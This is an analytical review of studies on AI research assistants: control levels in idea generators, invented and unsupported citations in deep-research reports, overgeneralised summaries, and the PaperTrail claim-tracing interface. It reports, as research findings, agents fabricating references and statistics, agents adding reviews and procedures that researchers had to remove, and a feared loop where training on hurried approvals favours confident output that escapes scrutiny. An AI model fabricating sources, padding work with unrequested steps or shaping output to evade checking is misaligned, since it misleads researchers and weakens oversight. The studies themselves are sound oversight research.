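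*ResearchCube* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives users direct control over idea generation. The user describes a research interest, and the system proposes five trade-offs, such as theory-driven versus data-driven work. She chooses up to three as the axes of a cube, and the system generates ideas and places them inside it. If she drags an idea towards one end of an axis, the system offers to rewrite it to fit the new position. If she thinks the system misplaced the idea, she can correct its score without changing the text. She can also merge two ideas by dragging one onto the other.

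One participant, interested in using data from wearable devices to predict health, chose three axes: complex or simple models, data privacy or data use, and individuals or populations. The participant dragged a complex proposal towards simplicity and greater data use, which produced a new idea about lightweight real-time processing, and then merged that idea with another about sensors.

Eleven student researchers tried ResearchCube on their own topics for about 30 minutes on average. Its mean usability score was 77.5 out of 100, but individual scores ranged from 45 to 100. People who described themselves as spatial thinkers liked moving through the cube, while others found it tiring. One participant said the system offered a feeling of control that was missing when asking a chatbot for ideas. Several valued the axes more for making them think about what they wanted from a project. The AI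 cannot easily choose between trade-offs for them.

Merging ideas was less popular. One participant couldn't find what was new in a merged idea and said, "Everything seems to make sense". They asked for a record of which ideas had gone into it, and also found that repeated merging made the ideas converge.

The study had no comparison group, and nobody checked whether the ideas were new or likely to work. The axes don't help much with judging either. For example, an idea can have the balance of theory and data that a researcher wants and still copy a published method.

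### Whether the recommendations reduce errors

Ye, Lee and colleagues read descriptions of published systems and identified features that seemed likely to keep users engaged. This is a reasonable way to generate design ideas, but they did not compare error rates between tools that follow their recommendations and tools that don't, so the survey can't show which features work. It also leaves out tools that failed and never led to a publication, which may have had many of the same features.

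Evaluations of individual tools do little to fill this gap, because many measure how users feel. *ScholarMate* (2025), on a tool for qualitative analysis, reports average satisfaction of 4.5 out of 5 and very low frustration in a small sample. Satisfaction can mislead, as it did in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, because a user who accepts every suggestion may feel less frustration than one who checks them.

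A direct test would change only one feature of the tool. For SenseMate, researchers could hide the suggestions for half the participants and show them automatically to the other half, with one suggestion in ten deliberately wrong. They would then compare over-reliance and under-reliance in the two groups. The next section describes an experiment on idea generation that varies the amount of control but doesn't plant errors.

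Ye, Lee and colleagues recognise that control alone may not be enough, and call for interfaces that encourage criticism, for example by asking users to justify including an AI contribution. Such a request would matter most for users who can make edits but never feel the need to.

### Do agents push people out of the loop?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) doubt that better interfaces can solve the problem. An overseer needs to know what the agent is doing, understand the subject and pay attention. They argue that long use of AI weakens all three, because the person does less of the work and spends more time approving what the agent has done.

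Mitchell and colleagues add that poor oversight could make the agent worse. Developers often train or evaluate systems using people's approval. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training may favour confident summaries that invite little scrutiny, making later errors harder to catch. They present this feedback loop as a possibility and do not demonstrate it in a working system.

Their argument is a problem for designs that rely on showing users more. An agent may produce searches, notes and drafts faster than anyone can read them. Our researcher could have every step of a 30-minute search on her screen and still miss the one where the agent misread a trial.

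Deep Cognition's users intervened when clarifying the question or choosing sources, and mostly left the summarising of web pages to the agent. One user said, "I will assume that AI can find useful information by itself". Ye, Cai and colleagues regard this as sensible delegation, and it does save attention for decisions where the user's knowledge matters. But an agent can misreport a source when summarising it, so these users controlled the direction of the search and had little protection against errors in the text.

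Supporters of control features can reply that current agents exclude people because of how developers built them, which developers can change. Ye, Cai and colleagues also worry that automation erodes skill, and see that as a reason to involve people throughout the search. The graduates' 16 correct answers, compared with 9 for the agent alone, suggest that people can contribute a good deal when an agent lets them.

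Mitchell and colleagues accept part of this reply. They recommend interface features such as having the agent group related actions for review and requiring explicit verification before important steps. But they consider such tools "necessary, but insufficient", because using them well takes skill and attention that they believe people are losing. They therefore also want organisations to schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks and have them regularly work without AI.

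The evidence does not settle the disagreement. Deep Cognition's users worked with it only briefly, so the study could not detect a gradual loss of skill. Evidence for such a loss is mixed, as the Polish and Norwegian colonoscopy studies showed. If users do lose skill, control features could become less beneficial over time. The group with middle-school-level knowledge used the same agent as the graduates and got only one more answer right than the agent did alone.

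Some of the organisational remedies are also hard to apply in research. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the person overseeing an agent should not benefit from approving its output. But the scientist who checks an agent's literature review is usually the one who wants to finish the paper. A coauthor who did not run the search could check it instead, although coauthors also benefit from publication.

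They also propose planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the user catches them. A research assistant could add one false claim to each report and reveal it once the user has finished checking. If our researcher caught 12 out of 20, she would learn that she probably misses a substantial share of similar errors, which ordinary use would not show her. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use such monitoring to judge staff, so the results should probably go only to the researcher. The tool would also have to remove every planted claim, since one left behind could end up in a published paper.

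## How much control researchers need over an idea generator: a three-level experiment

Designers who want to give users control still have to decide how much. Comparing existing tools doesn't help much, because they differ in too many other ways. For *Who Owns Creativity and Who Does the Work?* (2026), Liu, Choi and colleagues at the University of Texas built one idea generator with three levels of control and randomly assigned each of 54 researchers to one level. More control brought no clear benefit in users' ratings, but the experiment was too small to rule one out. The interviews give a better idea of how users used the control they had.

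### One proposal at three levels

The system has three AI agents. The Ideator turns keywords into one-sentence "seed ideas". The Writer expands the chosen idea into a proposal with a literature review, research questions and a study plan, using papers from academic databases. The Evaluator criticises the proposal's novelty, feasibility and impact and suggests improvements, which the other two agents carry out. The Ideator and Writer ran on GPT-4.1. The Evaluator ran on a different model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, because models tend to rate their own writing higher.

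| What the user can do | Low | Medium | Intensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter keywords, choose and edit a seed idea | yes | yes | yes |
| Search for papers and choose which to use | no | yes | yes |
| Tell the Writer how to change a section | no | yes | yes |
| Change the Evaluator's criteria | no | yes | yes |
| Edit the text, or highlight a passage for the AI to rewrite | no | no | yes |
| Rate critiques, request more, reword suggested improvements | no | no | yes |

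At every level, users could also undo changes and look through a record of the agents' steps.

One participant with intensive control was a doctoral student who works on the security of open-source software. He entered three topics, including "toxicity analysis", and got four seed ideas. He chose and edited one about a dashboard that would track hostility among developers and relate it to security flaws. A search returned 100 papers, and he selected eight after opening some of them. After the Writer drafted the literature review, he asked for more technical detail. He also asked for more research questions and told the Writer to "think like an esteemed computer science researcher". The Writer then gave him three questions instead of two, each with two sub-questions.

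He then ran the Evaluator, requested extra critiques, gave three of its comments a thumbs-up, and had the agents revise the whole proposal. The revision added six papers he had not selected. He looked it over and saved it about 17 minutes after he started.

He could have done nearly all of this with medium control. He would have lost the thumbs-up button and the extra critiques, but the published account includes no edits by him to the proposal's text. With low control, he would have edited the seed idea, then the agents would have chosen the papers and revisions and given him a finished proposal. If he disliked a research question, he could only have generated another proposal.

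His extra control did not ensure that he checked the result. The final rewrite and his review of it together took about three minutes, too little time to read six papers. Unless he already knew the papers, he could not tell whether the proposal described them correctly.

### Ratings and behaviour

The participants were 40 doctoral students, 7 postdoctoral researchers and 7 professors or research scientists, in fields from chemistry to political science. Each spent about 35 to 40 minutes writing proposals in their own field during a video call, then completed a survey and an interview. In early trials, the team asked each person to use all three levels, but people got tired and tended to prefer the ideas they produced last. The team excluded three participants whose survey scores an algorithm flagged as extreme, leaving 17 people at each level.

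The survey used two standard questionnaires, each scored from 0 to 100. One measures how well a tool supports creative work, such as exploring ideas or expressing oneself, and gives more weight to the aspects the user considers important. The other measures workload, including mental demand, time pressure and frustration.

| Average | Low | Medium | Intensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity support | 59.7 | 53.1 | 63.2 |
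| Workload | 50.4 | 52.6 | 51.6 |
| Full proposals requested per hour | 11.8 | 6.3 | 5.6 |
| Section changes requested per hour | – | 11.4 | 7.1 |

Neither creativity support nor workload differed significantly between the levels of control, but behaviour did. People with low control requested full proposals about twice as often as the others, since they had no other way to change a draft. People with medium control requested more section changes than people with intensive control, who could also edit the text directly. These differences mostly result from which buttons each group had.

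At intensive control, participants used the less demanding extra features most. They rated critiques 9.6 times an hour on average, saved their own edits 2.5 times and reworded a suggested improvement 0.6 times. Liu, Choi and colleagues interpret the use of these features as a sign of deeper engagement, but a thumbs-up takes only a second, and the log doesn't record whether the person thought about the critique first.

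### What 51 participants can show

The team calculated beforehand that it would need 160 participants to detect a medium effect, or a difference of roughly 10 points in creativity support. It settled for 54 because long sessions with interviews are hard to arrange and the typical study in this field has only 18. With 51 people, a real medium effect would produce a significant result only about a third of the time, so the lack of significance is weak evidence that control makes no difference.

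The experiment settles little about how the control levels differ. People with intensive control scored 10 points higher on creativity support than people with medium control. But the published averages and standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval (the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well) from about 4 points in favour of medium control to 24 in favour of intensive control. The workload averages are much closer, but the true average at intensive control could still be anywhere from about 8 points lower to 10 points higher than at low control.

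Liu, Choi and colleagues read more into the dip at medium control than these numbers support. They suggest that this level had enough controls to create extra work but too few to make people feel in charge. This is plausible, because a user who spots one wrong sentence at medium control has to ask the Writer to revise the section, then reread all of it in case something else has changed. But if the levels made no difference, medium control would come last a third of the time by chance.

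An earlier experiment offers limited support for such a dip. In *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration*, Dhillon, Golub and Molaei (2024) had 131 people write short arguments with no AI, with suggestions for the next sentence, and with suggestions for the next paragraph. Paragraph suggestions improved writing quality and speed, but sentence suggestions did not significantly improve either. A small amount of help may interrupt people without saving them much work. However, this experiment varied how much the AI wrote, not how much of its work people could change, so the two results may have different causes.

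The Texas team found that people who reported a higher workload tended to report less creativity support at low control (a correlation of −0.56) and medium control (−0.57). At intensive control the correlation was weaker (−0.21) and not significant, which the team sees as a more favourable balance between workload and creativity support. With 17 people per group, though, the difference between −0.57 and −0.21 is not significant either.

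More participants would have made these comparisons more reliable, but the study would still not have measured over-reliance, because nobody planted errors in the proposals or counted how many real errors people caught. Nobody carried out the proposed studies either, which matters because appealing ideas often disappoint when tried. Participants at all three levels had doubts. One with intensive control said the ideas looked "very fancy" but were not something her group could do.

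### From forming ideas to checking them

In the interviews, participants said the system made proposals easy to produce but left them with a lot to check, including citations, methods and feasibility. One doctoral student described adopting "a reviewer mindset" because she would be responsible for anything she submitted. A professor said researchers were moving towards reviewing, editing and commenting on what AI writes.

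Checking was hardest when a proposal went beyond what the user knew. One participant got a proposal that used social network analysis, a way of studying connections between people, and could not judge whether it suited her research question. With intensive control, she could have rewritten every sentence, but she didn't know which ones were wrong. Another participant asked for the length of a biological material and could easily confirm the answer, five to ten kilobase pairs, because it was within the range his supervisor had suggested.

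In *Managing Verification Debt*, Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) use the term "verification debt" for such checks when they are still undone after later work has started to depend on the claim. An unchecked suggestion creates no debt while the researcher still treats it as a suggestion. But if the participant with the network analysis designs her survey around it, she may have to redo the survey if the method turns out not to fit.

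Celik and Al-Hashimi recommend a shared map of a project's claims, sources and assumptions that records who has checked each one. Before an important decision, someone must either finish the outstanding checks or explicitly accept the risk. If a claim is outside the researcher's expertise, a qualified colleague should check it first. This would address the network analysis problem better than another editing feature. However, the proposal is untested, keeping the map up to date would take work, and colleagues have limited time. *How to Craft the Right Language AI Policy For Your Research Group* (2026) warns that checking tends to fall on junior researchers and women, and suggests making whoever uses the tool responsible for verifying its output.

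Some participants accepted text without this checking. One doctoral student with intensive control said the citations and reasonable tone made it easier to accept the output as true, even though he "hadn't worked through the reasoning" himself. He said writing things out by hand helps him think about them more deeply. A postdoctoral researcher said writing a literature review can be tedious but leads her to discover a lot. When the Writer produces the first draft, users lose this opportunity to think and make discoveries, and editing the draft afterwards may not fully restore it.

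The doctoral student with the dashboard proposal said reviewing should definitely not be left to AI, because it "cannot judge scientific soundness". That is hard to reconcile with his acknowledgment that the AI had done most of his literature review and had evaluated the idea's feasibility and novelty.

The interviews are good evidence that some researchers experience this shift from forming ideas to checking them, but weaker evidence of how common it is. The interviewers asked participants whether the human role was shifting from writing to reviewing AI-generated content, which may have prompted some to agree. The team did not record how long people spent checking, and no group wrote proposals without AI. Still, the workers surveyed by Lee and colleagues described a similar shift from producing material to checking it.

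### When controls add work without adding thought

Controls also take attention away from the research. One participant with medium control kept changing the evaluation criteria and then had to compare versions to see what each change had done. Another, with intensive control, highlighted a sentence and asked for more detail, but the AI replaced the whole paragraph and removed information he needed. Even a participant with low control, who was glad to have fewer decisions to make, said she still had to coordinate everything in her head.

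Researchers can also spend their effort restraining the agents. *When Algorithmic Exploration Becomes Cheap* (2026) describes researchers using AI agents to develop algorithms for chip design. In 4 of 16 selected interventions from one project, the researchers cut back reviews and procedures that the agents had added. These interventions were useful but contributed no technical ideas.

Finer control can save users work when it lets them change only what they want to change. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), people could return to a single step of an AI agent's work and correct it there. Their instructions averaged 13 words, compared with about 28 when they had to explain the task again, and they felt more in control. An editing feature that rewrites a whole paragraph when the user selects one sentence lacks this advantage.

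Saving work still doesn't make anyone think harder about an idea. A larger experiment suggests that this depends on what the AI asks people to do. Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, asked 486 people in the UK to find new uses for car features such as cameras and sensors. Two groups worked without AI or with an ordinary chatbot. The other three first wrote an idea of their own and then received different kinds of help:

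- In the rewriting group, the AI developed the idea, and people could edit the result.
- In the suggestion group, the AI offered three alternative ideas and then three ways to develop the one they chose.
- In the question group, the AI offered alternatives based on analogies from other fields, then asked questions about the one they chose.

People found suggestions and questions about equally demanding, with workload scores of 58 and 60 out of 100, compared with 41 for rewriting. The team then examined 20 conversations from each group to see how much people had developed their ideas. In the rewriting group, 90% accepted the AI's version. In the suggestion group, 80% added nothing or only minor details, many of which the AI had already proposed. Everyone in the question group developed their idea substantially. One person who had suggested using car cameras for video calls learned that the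 cameras also work in the dark and turned the idea into a security system.

Choosing among suggestions can therefore be tiring without getting people to contribute much. Many of the Texas system's controls involve similar choices, such as picking seed ideas, rating critiques and selecting improvements. Its Evaluator could instead prompt the user to say what result would make her abandon the dashboard project, for example, and revise the proposal only after she answers.

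The questions may not explain all of the improvement, because the question group also received analogies. Maier and colleagues did not study researchers or test whether participants noticed errors. Experts from the car industry gave the highest average rating to ideas that the AI had rewritten (3.11, against 2.96 with questions and 2.68 without AI), so someone who only wants one good idea could reasonably let the AI write it, but the rewritten ideas were more alike. In a second experiment, 640 people developed products for students, and questions again improved quality compared with working without AI.

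### Whose idea it is

At the end of the Texas experiment, 27 of the 51 participants (53%) described their proposal as co-created, 16 (31%) as AI work and 8 (16%) as human work. The team did not test whether these answers differed by level of control because the groups were too small, but it saw no strong influence.

In interviews, some participants based ownership on who had the idea and others on who did the work, which may explain this result. Two doctoral students with intensive control said that the main idea was theirs and that the AI had written or worked out much of the rest. One gave himself 70% of the credit because he thought the idea mattered most. The other gave the AI 80% because it had supplied the technical details needed to carry out the study. A participant with low control, who had the least say over the text, claimed 90% of the idea.

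People may also have felt similar ownership at all three levels because the AI always wrote the first draft. Maier and colleagues, who varied the AI's role more sharply, did find a difference. On a seven-point scale, people rated their ownership at 6.1 without AI, 5.7 when the AI asked questions, and 5.0 when it rewrote their idea.

A researcher who feels that a proposal is her own could be more careful with it because she will have to defend it, or she could be less willing to look for its flaws. The Texas data cannot show which effect is stronger. Her sense of ownership is also not evidence that the idea is original.

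Funders may judge ownership differently from the researcher. Under US National Institutes of Health policy (NIH, 2025), an application does not count as the applicant's original idea if AI substantially developed it or any of its sections. The notice does not define "substantially", but the student who gave himself 70% of the credit had let the AI do most of the writing, so he could well have trouble submitting his proposal. NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025) says applicants may still use AI in limited ways to reduce administrative work.

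The same policy limits each lead researcher to six applications a year, after some used AI tools to submit more than 40 in a single round. One participant in Texas foresaw this problem. She liked how quickly the system produced proposals, but said she would keep generating ideas and could never carry out that much research. An applicant who submits 40 proposals has probably not checked them all carefully, so reviewers have to do much of the checking.

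NLnet (2026), a foundation that funds open internet technology, at first allowed applicants moderate use of AI if they documented it. It then received "an avalanche of additional proposals lacking maturity and relevance", which its experts found exhausting to read. In October 2026 it barred applicants from using generative AI to write proposals, except for accessibility needs.

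## Checking literature summaries against their sources: the PaperTrail experiment

A researcher who receives a generated proposal has to check its feasibility, methods and citations. People often skip the citations because checking them means finding and reading the papers, though this should be the easiest check, since a cited paper either supports a statement or it doesn't. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that traces each claim in an AI answer to a passage in a paper. The interface lowered users' trust in the AI, but they edited its text no more than before.

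### How summaries fail

The simplest failure is a citation to a source that does not exist. In *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled*, Romanov and Niederer (2025) asked Google's deep-research agent for research articles three times. Its reports contained three invented references, including one with a made-up preprint number.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) measured how often ten models and agents cited invented web links. Rao and colleagues tried to open the cited links, then looked for the dead ones in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Depending on the model, 3% to 13% of links were dead and had no record in the archive, which suggests that the pages never existed. The researchers regard these rates as lower bounds, but a real page that has gone offline would also count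 as invented if the archive missed it.

The two deep-research agents invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for chatbots that run a single search. Google's agent produced most of the agents' links and invented 13.3% of its own. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight chatbots.

Software can remove most dead links without reading any sources. When Rao and colleagues let three newer models test and replace their own links, the share of confirmed dead links fell below 1%. The status of between 10% and 20% of links remained unclear, often because a website blocked the test.

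A working link can still lead to a source that does not support the claim. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that repeatedly attached an invented statistic to a real source. A summary of nap research could likewise report a 14% gain in vocabulary and cite a real trial that contains no such figure.

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) checked whether the citations in AI reports led to a working page, whether the page was relevant, and whether it supported the claim. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant. But the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims, depending on the model.

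As the researchers raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Onweller and colleagues suspect that models confuse their sources when they have to combine more of them.

These figures probably overstate the problem for literature reviews. The questions called for general web research, and the language model that judged the claims counted uncertain cases as unsupported. The software also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including some it may not have been meant to cover. A claim can also be true even if the cited page doesn't support it.

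In the third kind of failure, the source is real and relevant, but the summary states its finding too broadly. One trial found that the drug dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The model LLaMA 3.3 described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group, leaving out the doses, the length of the trial and the comparison with a placebo.

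This example comes from *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* by Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), who examined 4,900 summaries by ten models. They also compared AI and human expert summaries of 100 medical articles. The odds of a broad claim were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries. Odds differ from rates. For example, if 20% of the expert summaries contained a broad claim, about 55% of the AI summaries would.

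The models date from 2023 to early 2025 and differed considerably. Summaries by the Claude models were not significantly broader than the originals. Peters and Chin-Yee also counted a change from "was associated" to "is associated" as a broader claim, which many researchers would consider harmless.

A prompt that told the models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad claim. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that mentioning inaccuracy made it more likely, just as people told not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one. But the prompt also asked for a "comprehensive and information-dense" summary, and a fuller summary has more sentences that could contain a broad claim.

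Summaries also leave out relevant work, and repeating the request can reveal some of it. Romanov and Niederer ran one prompt three times on each of the deep-research agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The nine reports cited 157 different papers, and only three appeared in all nine.

Romanov and Niederer measured the overlap between two reports by dividing the number of papers that both cite by the number that either cites. The average was 31% for ChatGPT, 23% for Claude and 9% for Gemini. They conclude that about 70% of references changed even for ChatGPT, but this overstates the change. Two reports with 20 references each and an overlap of 31% share nine or ten papers, so about half of each list stays the same.

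Another commercial agent was far less consistent. *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* (2026) describes ten runs of an identical prompt. The median overlap between two runs was just over 1% for citations and about 12% for the organisations, AI models and other entities that the reports mentioned, and the tenth run still added new entities.

Much of this variation probably comes from the search. In *TaxoBench* (2026), results barely changed across three runs when models organised a fixed set of papers, but varied more when agents had to find the papers themselves.

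Reports with different references may each cover everything essential, since a broad question may have hundreds of suitable references. The differences matter more if our nap researcher needs every trial on naps and vocabulary. She could combine several runs, as Romanov and Niederer suggest, since three runs of ChatGPT found 40 papers, about twice as many as one. But every run may miss the same trial if the agent can't access the journal that published it.

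### Where the errors enter

Models are much better at reporting on a single paper than at combining several. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) found GPT-5 models indistinguishable from experts at extracting evidence from individual biomedical papers, although they had trouble criticising methods and spotting contradictions.

Hirsch and colleagues found a similar pattern inside three open-source deep-research systems. In each system, one AI agent searches for sources and summarizes them, another turns the results into notes, and a main agent writes the final report. The team compared sentences from each agent with the material that agent had received, and counted unsupported statements and citation mistakes.

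In Nvidia's AI-Q, only 3.8% of the passages copied from single documents had lost important context. When the search agent summarised all the documents from a search together, 62% of its sentences contained a mistake. In the notes, 71% of sentences contained a mistake. In another system, MS-Agent, under 1% of the sentences in summaries of single documents contained a mistake.

The team then traced errors in the final reports to their origin. The main agent had introduced 84.7% of them in AI-Q, 52.6% in MS-Agent and all of them in the third system, which used a smaller model. In AI-Q, about 31% of the errors were unsupported statements and the rest were citation problems, such as a missing source.

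The main agent's share of the mistakes may be too high. The tracing started with the final report and stopped at the first mistake it found, so if two agents had introduced mistakes into the same sentence, only the later one was counted. The automatic labels also matched human judgement on only 76% of sentences.

Still, the results suggest that simply letting the main agent work from original passages instead of notes would help. When Hirsch and colleagues tried this in AI-Q, the share of claims with supporting citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. They used only 50 questions, and each figure has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so the true gain could be much smaller or larger.

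### Why a citation is not enough

Citations let readers check a summary but do little to speed up checking. If finding the relevant passage takes ten minutes per claim, checking a summary with 40 claims takes almost seven hours. If the other figures from the earlier cost-benefit example stay the same, ten-minute checks are worthwhile only when more than about 21% of claims are wrong.

Some of the audited models may well exceed that rate, but a reader who only opens each link and sees a suitable title would not notice. In the audit by Onweller and colleagues, all of GPT-5.4's links worked and 94% led to relevant pages, but the pages supported only 48% of its claims. At least 46 of every 100 citations therefore led to a relevant page that did not support the claim.

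### What sources and explanations do to reliance

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested whether showing sources reduces over-reliance. They asked 308 adults in the United States eight two-choice questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, participants saw a prepared answer from a fictional AI assistant called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong, but participants did not know this. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

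| Shown with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources alone increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones, but adding an explanation cancelled most of that reduction. This is a problem for literature tools because a summary is mostly explanation.

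Without sources or explanations, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often matched what participants would have guessed on their own. The comparison between designs is therefore more informative than the high rates of over-reliance.

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link to a source. When participants did open a link, they spent about twice as long on the question (2.1 minutes versus 1.1). When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source still agreed with Theta 63% of the time, compared with 76% for those who did not. Some of this difference may be because more careful people chose to open sources.

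Sources also made people more confident in their answers, even when Theta was wrong. On a seven-point scale, confidence rose from 4.92 to 5.43. Several participants said the mere presence of links made an answer more credible. The links in this experiment mostly led to accurate and relevant pages, so links as unreliable as those in the audits might reassure people just as much while protecting them less from errors.

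People were less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. They agreed with 70% of the answers that had one of the three self-contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of wrong answers with consistent explanations. One explanation, for instance, claimed that Brazil had more than two thirds of South America's population but gave figures that put it at about half. People could spot these contradictions without leaving the page, which is harder when a summary contradicts a 15-page paper.

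### How PaperTrail works

PaperTrail is meant to bring the relevant parts of the paper to the reader. It records the provenance of each claim, meaning the source passage on which the claim rests, in five steps:

1. Before anyone asks a question, the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro goes through each paper and extracts its claims as short statements that make sense on their own.
2. For each claim, software finds similar sentences in the paper and stores them as possible evidence, together with the sentences around them.
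3. When a user asks a question, a language model writes an answer from the papers. Gemini then splits this answer into claims and evidence.
4. The system selects the stored claims that are most relevant to the question, and Gemini pairs them with claims in the answer that have the same meaning.
5. Software compares the evidence in the answer with the evidence from the papers and flags anything without a close counterpart.

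The user can click a claim in the answer to see the matching claim from a paper and the evidence for it. Teal cards show the paper claims included in the answer, and red cards show relevant claims that the answer omits. A bar shows how many of the relevant claims the answer covers.

Suppose our nap researcher asks whether naps helped children remember new words, and the answer is yes. A teal card might show that children who napped recalled more words the next day. A red card might show that the advantage had disappeared a week later, so she would learn about this limitation without searching the paper for it.

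PaperTrail can reveal claims that an answer omits, but only if they come from papers it already has, so it can't find papers that the original search missed. It might also miss some overly broad claims, because Gemini could match "naps improve vocabulary" to a finding about one age group on one test.

PaperTrail's marks can also be wrong. Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested the extraction step on two existing collections of scientific claims. It recovered 88% of the claims that people had marked in biomedical abstracts and 62% of those in a collection produced by another language model. A claim that the system fails to extract can't appear on a red card. The test did not cover how well the system matches claims. Users also cannot easily tell whether a flag indicates an error in the answer or a gap in the stored claims.

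### Two editing tasks at NASA

Martin-Boyle and colleagues recruited scientists and research engineers from NASA. Thirty-eight completed the study, but the team excluded 12 who had rushed through without using the system, entered nonsense text, or said delays had kept them from engaging with it. Of the remaining 26, 24 had a master's degree or doctorate, and 21 used AI tools daily or weekly.

Each participant edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words, with a suggested 20 minutes for each. The first draft compared four papers on Mars exploration. The second defended one of these papers against possible criticism from reviewers, as if the participant had written the paper. While editing, participants could ask the AI their own questions or prepared ones about the papers.

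Participants used PaperTrail for one task and a plain-citation interface for the other, in random order. In the plain-citation interface, clicking a highlighted sentence in an AI answer showed the original passage from the paper. Most citations lead only to the paper as a whole, so the experiment may understate PaperTrail's advantage over ordinary citations.

To measure reliance, the team compared each draft with the participant's final version:

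reliance = 1 − (edit distance / length of the longer text)

Edit distance is the fewest words one must add, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. Before comparing the texts, software removed common words such as "in" and "the", but kept negations, and reduced the remaining words to their basic form, so that "improved" became "improve". A score of 1 therefore means that the participant changed at most these common words and the forms of other words.

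Suppose the draft contains the sentence "Short naps improve vocabulary in young children". Six of its words count towards the score: short, nap, improve, vocabulary, young and child. If an editor changes "vocabulary" to "word recall", the new sentence has seven. The change requires one replacement and one addition, so the reliance score is 1 − 2/7, or about 0.71.

### Less trust, similar editing

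After each task, participants rated their trust in the AI, their confidence in the edited text, their workload and the usability of the interface. The table shows the averages. Trust and confidence are on scales from 1 to 7, and p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the interface had no effect.

| Measure | Plain citations | PaperTrail | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI | 4.22 | 3.68 | .015 |
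| Reliance | 0.73 | 0.75 | .313 |
| Confidence | 4.27 | 4.05 | .525 |
| Workload | 4.10 | 4.12 | .838 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | .026 |
| Clicks | 8.3 | 12.5 | .137 |

Trust was significantly lower with PaperTrail, but reliance was almost the same. Martin-Boyle and colleagues conclude that the detailed evidence made people more cautious without changing what they did.

The fall in trust may be partly due to annoyance with the interface, not just caution. Participants also found PaperTrail less usable, and those who gave an interface a low usability score tended to report less trust in the AI (correlations of 0.74 for the plain-citation interface and 0.73 for PaperTrail). Although the trust questions were about the AI, the researchers acknowledge that people may not have separated it from the interface.

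The finding that reliance did not change is also uncertain. With 26 participants and widely varying scores, the experiment could easily have missed a true difference of 0.1, or about ten of every hundred words counted. It is good evidence against a large change in editing, but not against a modest one.

With plain citations, people who trusted the AI more changed less of its text (a correlation of 0.57). With PaperTrail, this correlation was close to zero. The researchers suggest that PaperTrail may have reassured some participants and alarmed others, which would also help explain the similar averages. They did not test this directly, and correlations from 26 people are imprecise.

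### Why caution might not lead to edits

Over half of the participants mentioned a lack of time. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". But the suggested time was the same for both interfaces, so time pressure can explain the result only if it made PaperTrail's extra information harder to use. This is plausible, since participants had to learn an unfamiliar interface and had more to read.

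Slow responses further reduced the time available. PaperTrail took about 90 seconds to answer a new question, mostly because it had to extract and match claims, so four new questions would have taken six of the 20 minutes. It answered prepared questions instantly, so people who used them spent less time waiting. The experiment may underestimate the effect of delays, because the team excluded some of the people who complained about them most.

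Participants' unfamiliarity with the papers probably mattered too. The team had excluded anyone who knew the papers well, so participants had little knowledge to help them spot mistakes. Some wanted to read the papers first, but each was at least 11 pages long. The stakes were also low, since nobody would publish the edited text. One participant did not believe everything the AI wrote but "figured it was close enough to complete the task at hand". This was reasonable by the cost-benefit rule, because an uncorrected error would have had no consequences for the participant.

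The evidence on clutter is mixed. One participant called the interface "cluttered" on a small laptop screen, where the panels showed only a line or two of text at a time. The lower usability score supports this complaint. But workload ratings were almost identical for the two interfaces, so the extra information does not seem to have made the task much more demanding.

Another possible explanation, which Martin-Boyle and colleagues do not discuss, is that PaperTrail marked claims in the AI's answers to questions, while the reliance score measured changes to a separate draft. To find an error in the draft, a participant had to ask about the right topic, inspect the claims in the answer and apply what they had learned to the draft. A participant could discover that an answer was incomplete, trust the AI less and still not know which sentence of the draft to change. Marking unsupported claims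 in the draft itself would remove these steps.

The experiment cannot separate these explanations because it varied only the interface. A follow-up could give half of the participants an hour instead of 20 minutes and ask everyone to work with papers from their own field. If PaperTrail then led to more corrections, the original result would reflect the conditions of the study more than the value of tracing claims.

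### What the reliance score misses

Even a large difference in the reliance score would have been hard to interpret. Making few edits to a draft is over-reliance only if the draft is wrong, and the researchers did not assess whether people's edits improved it.

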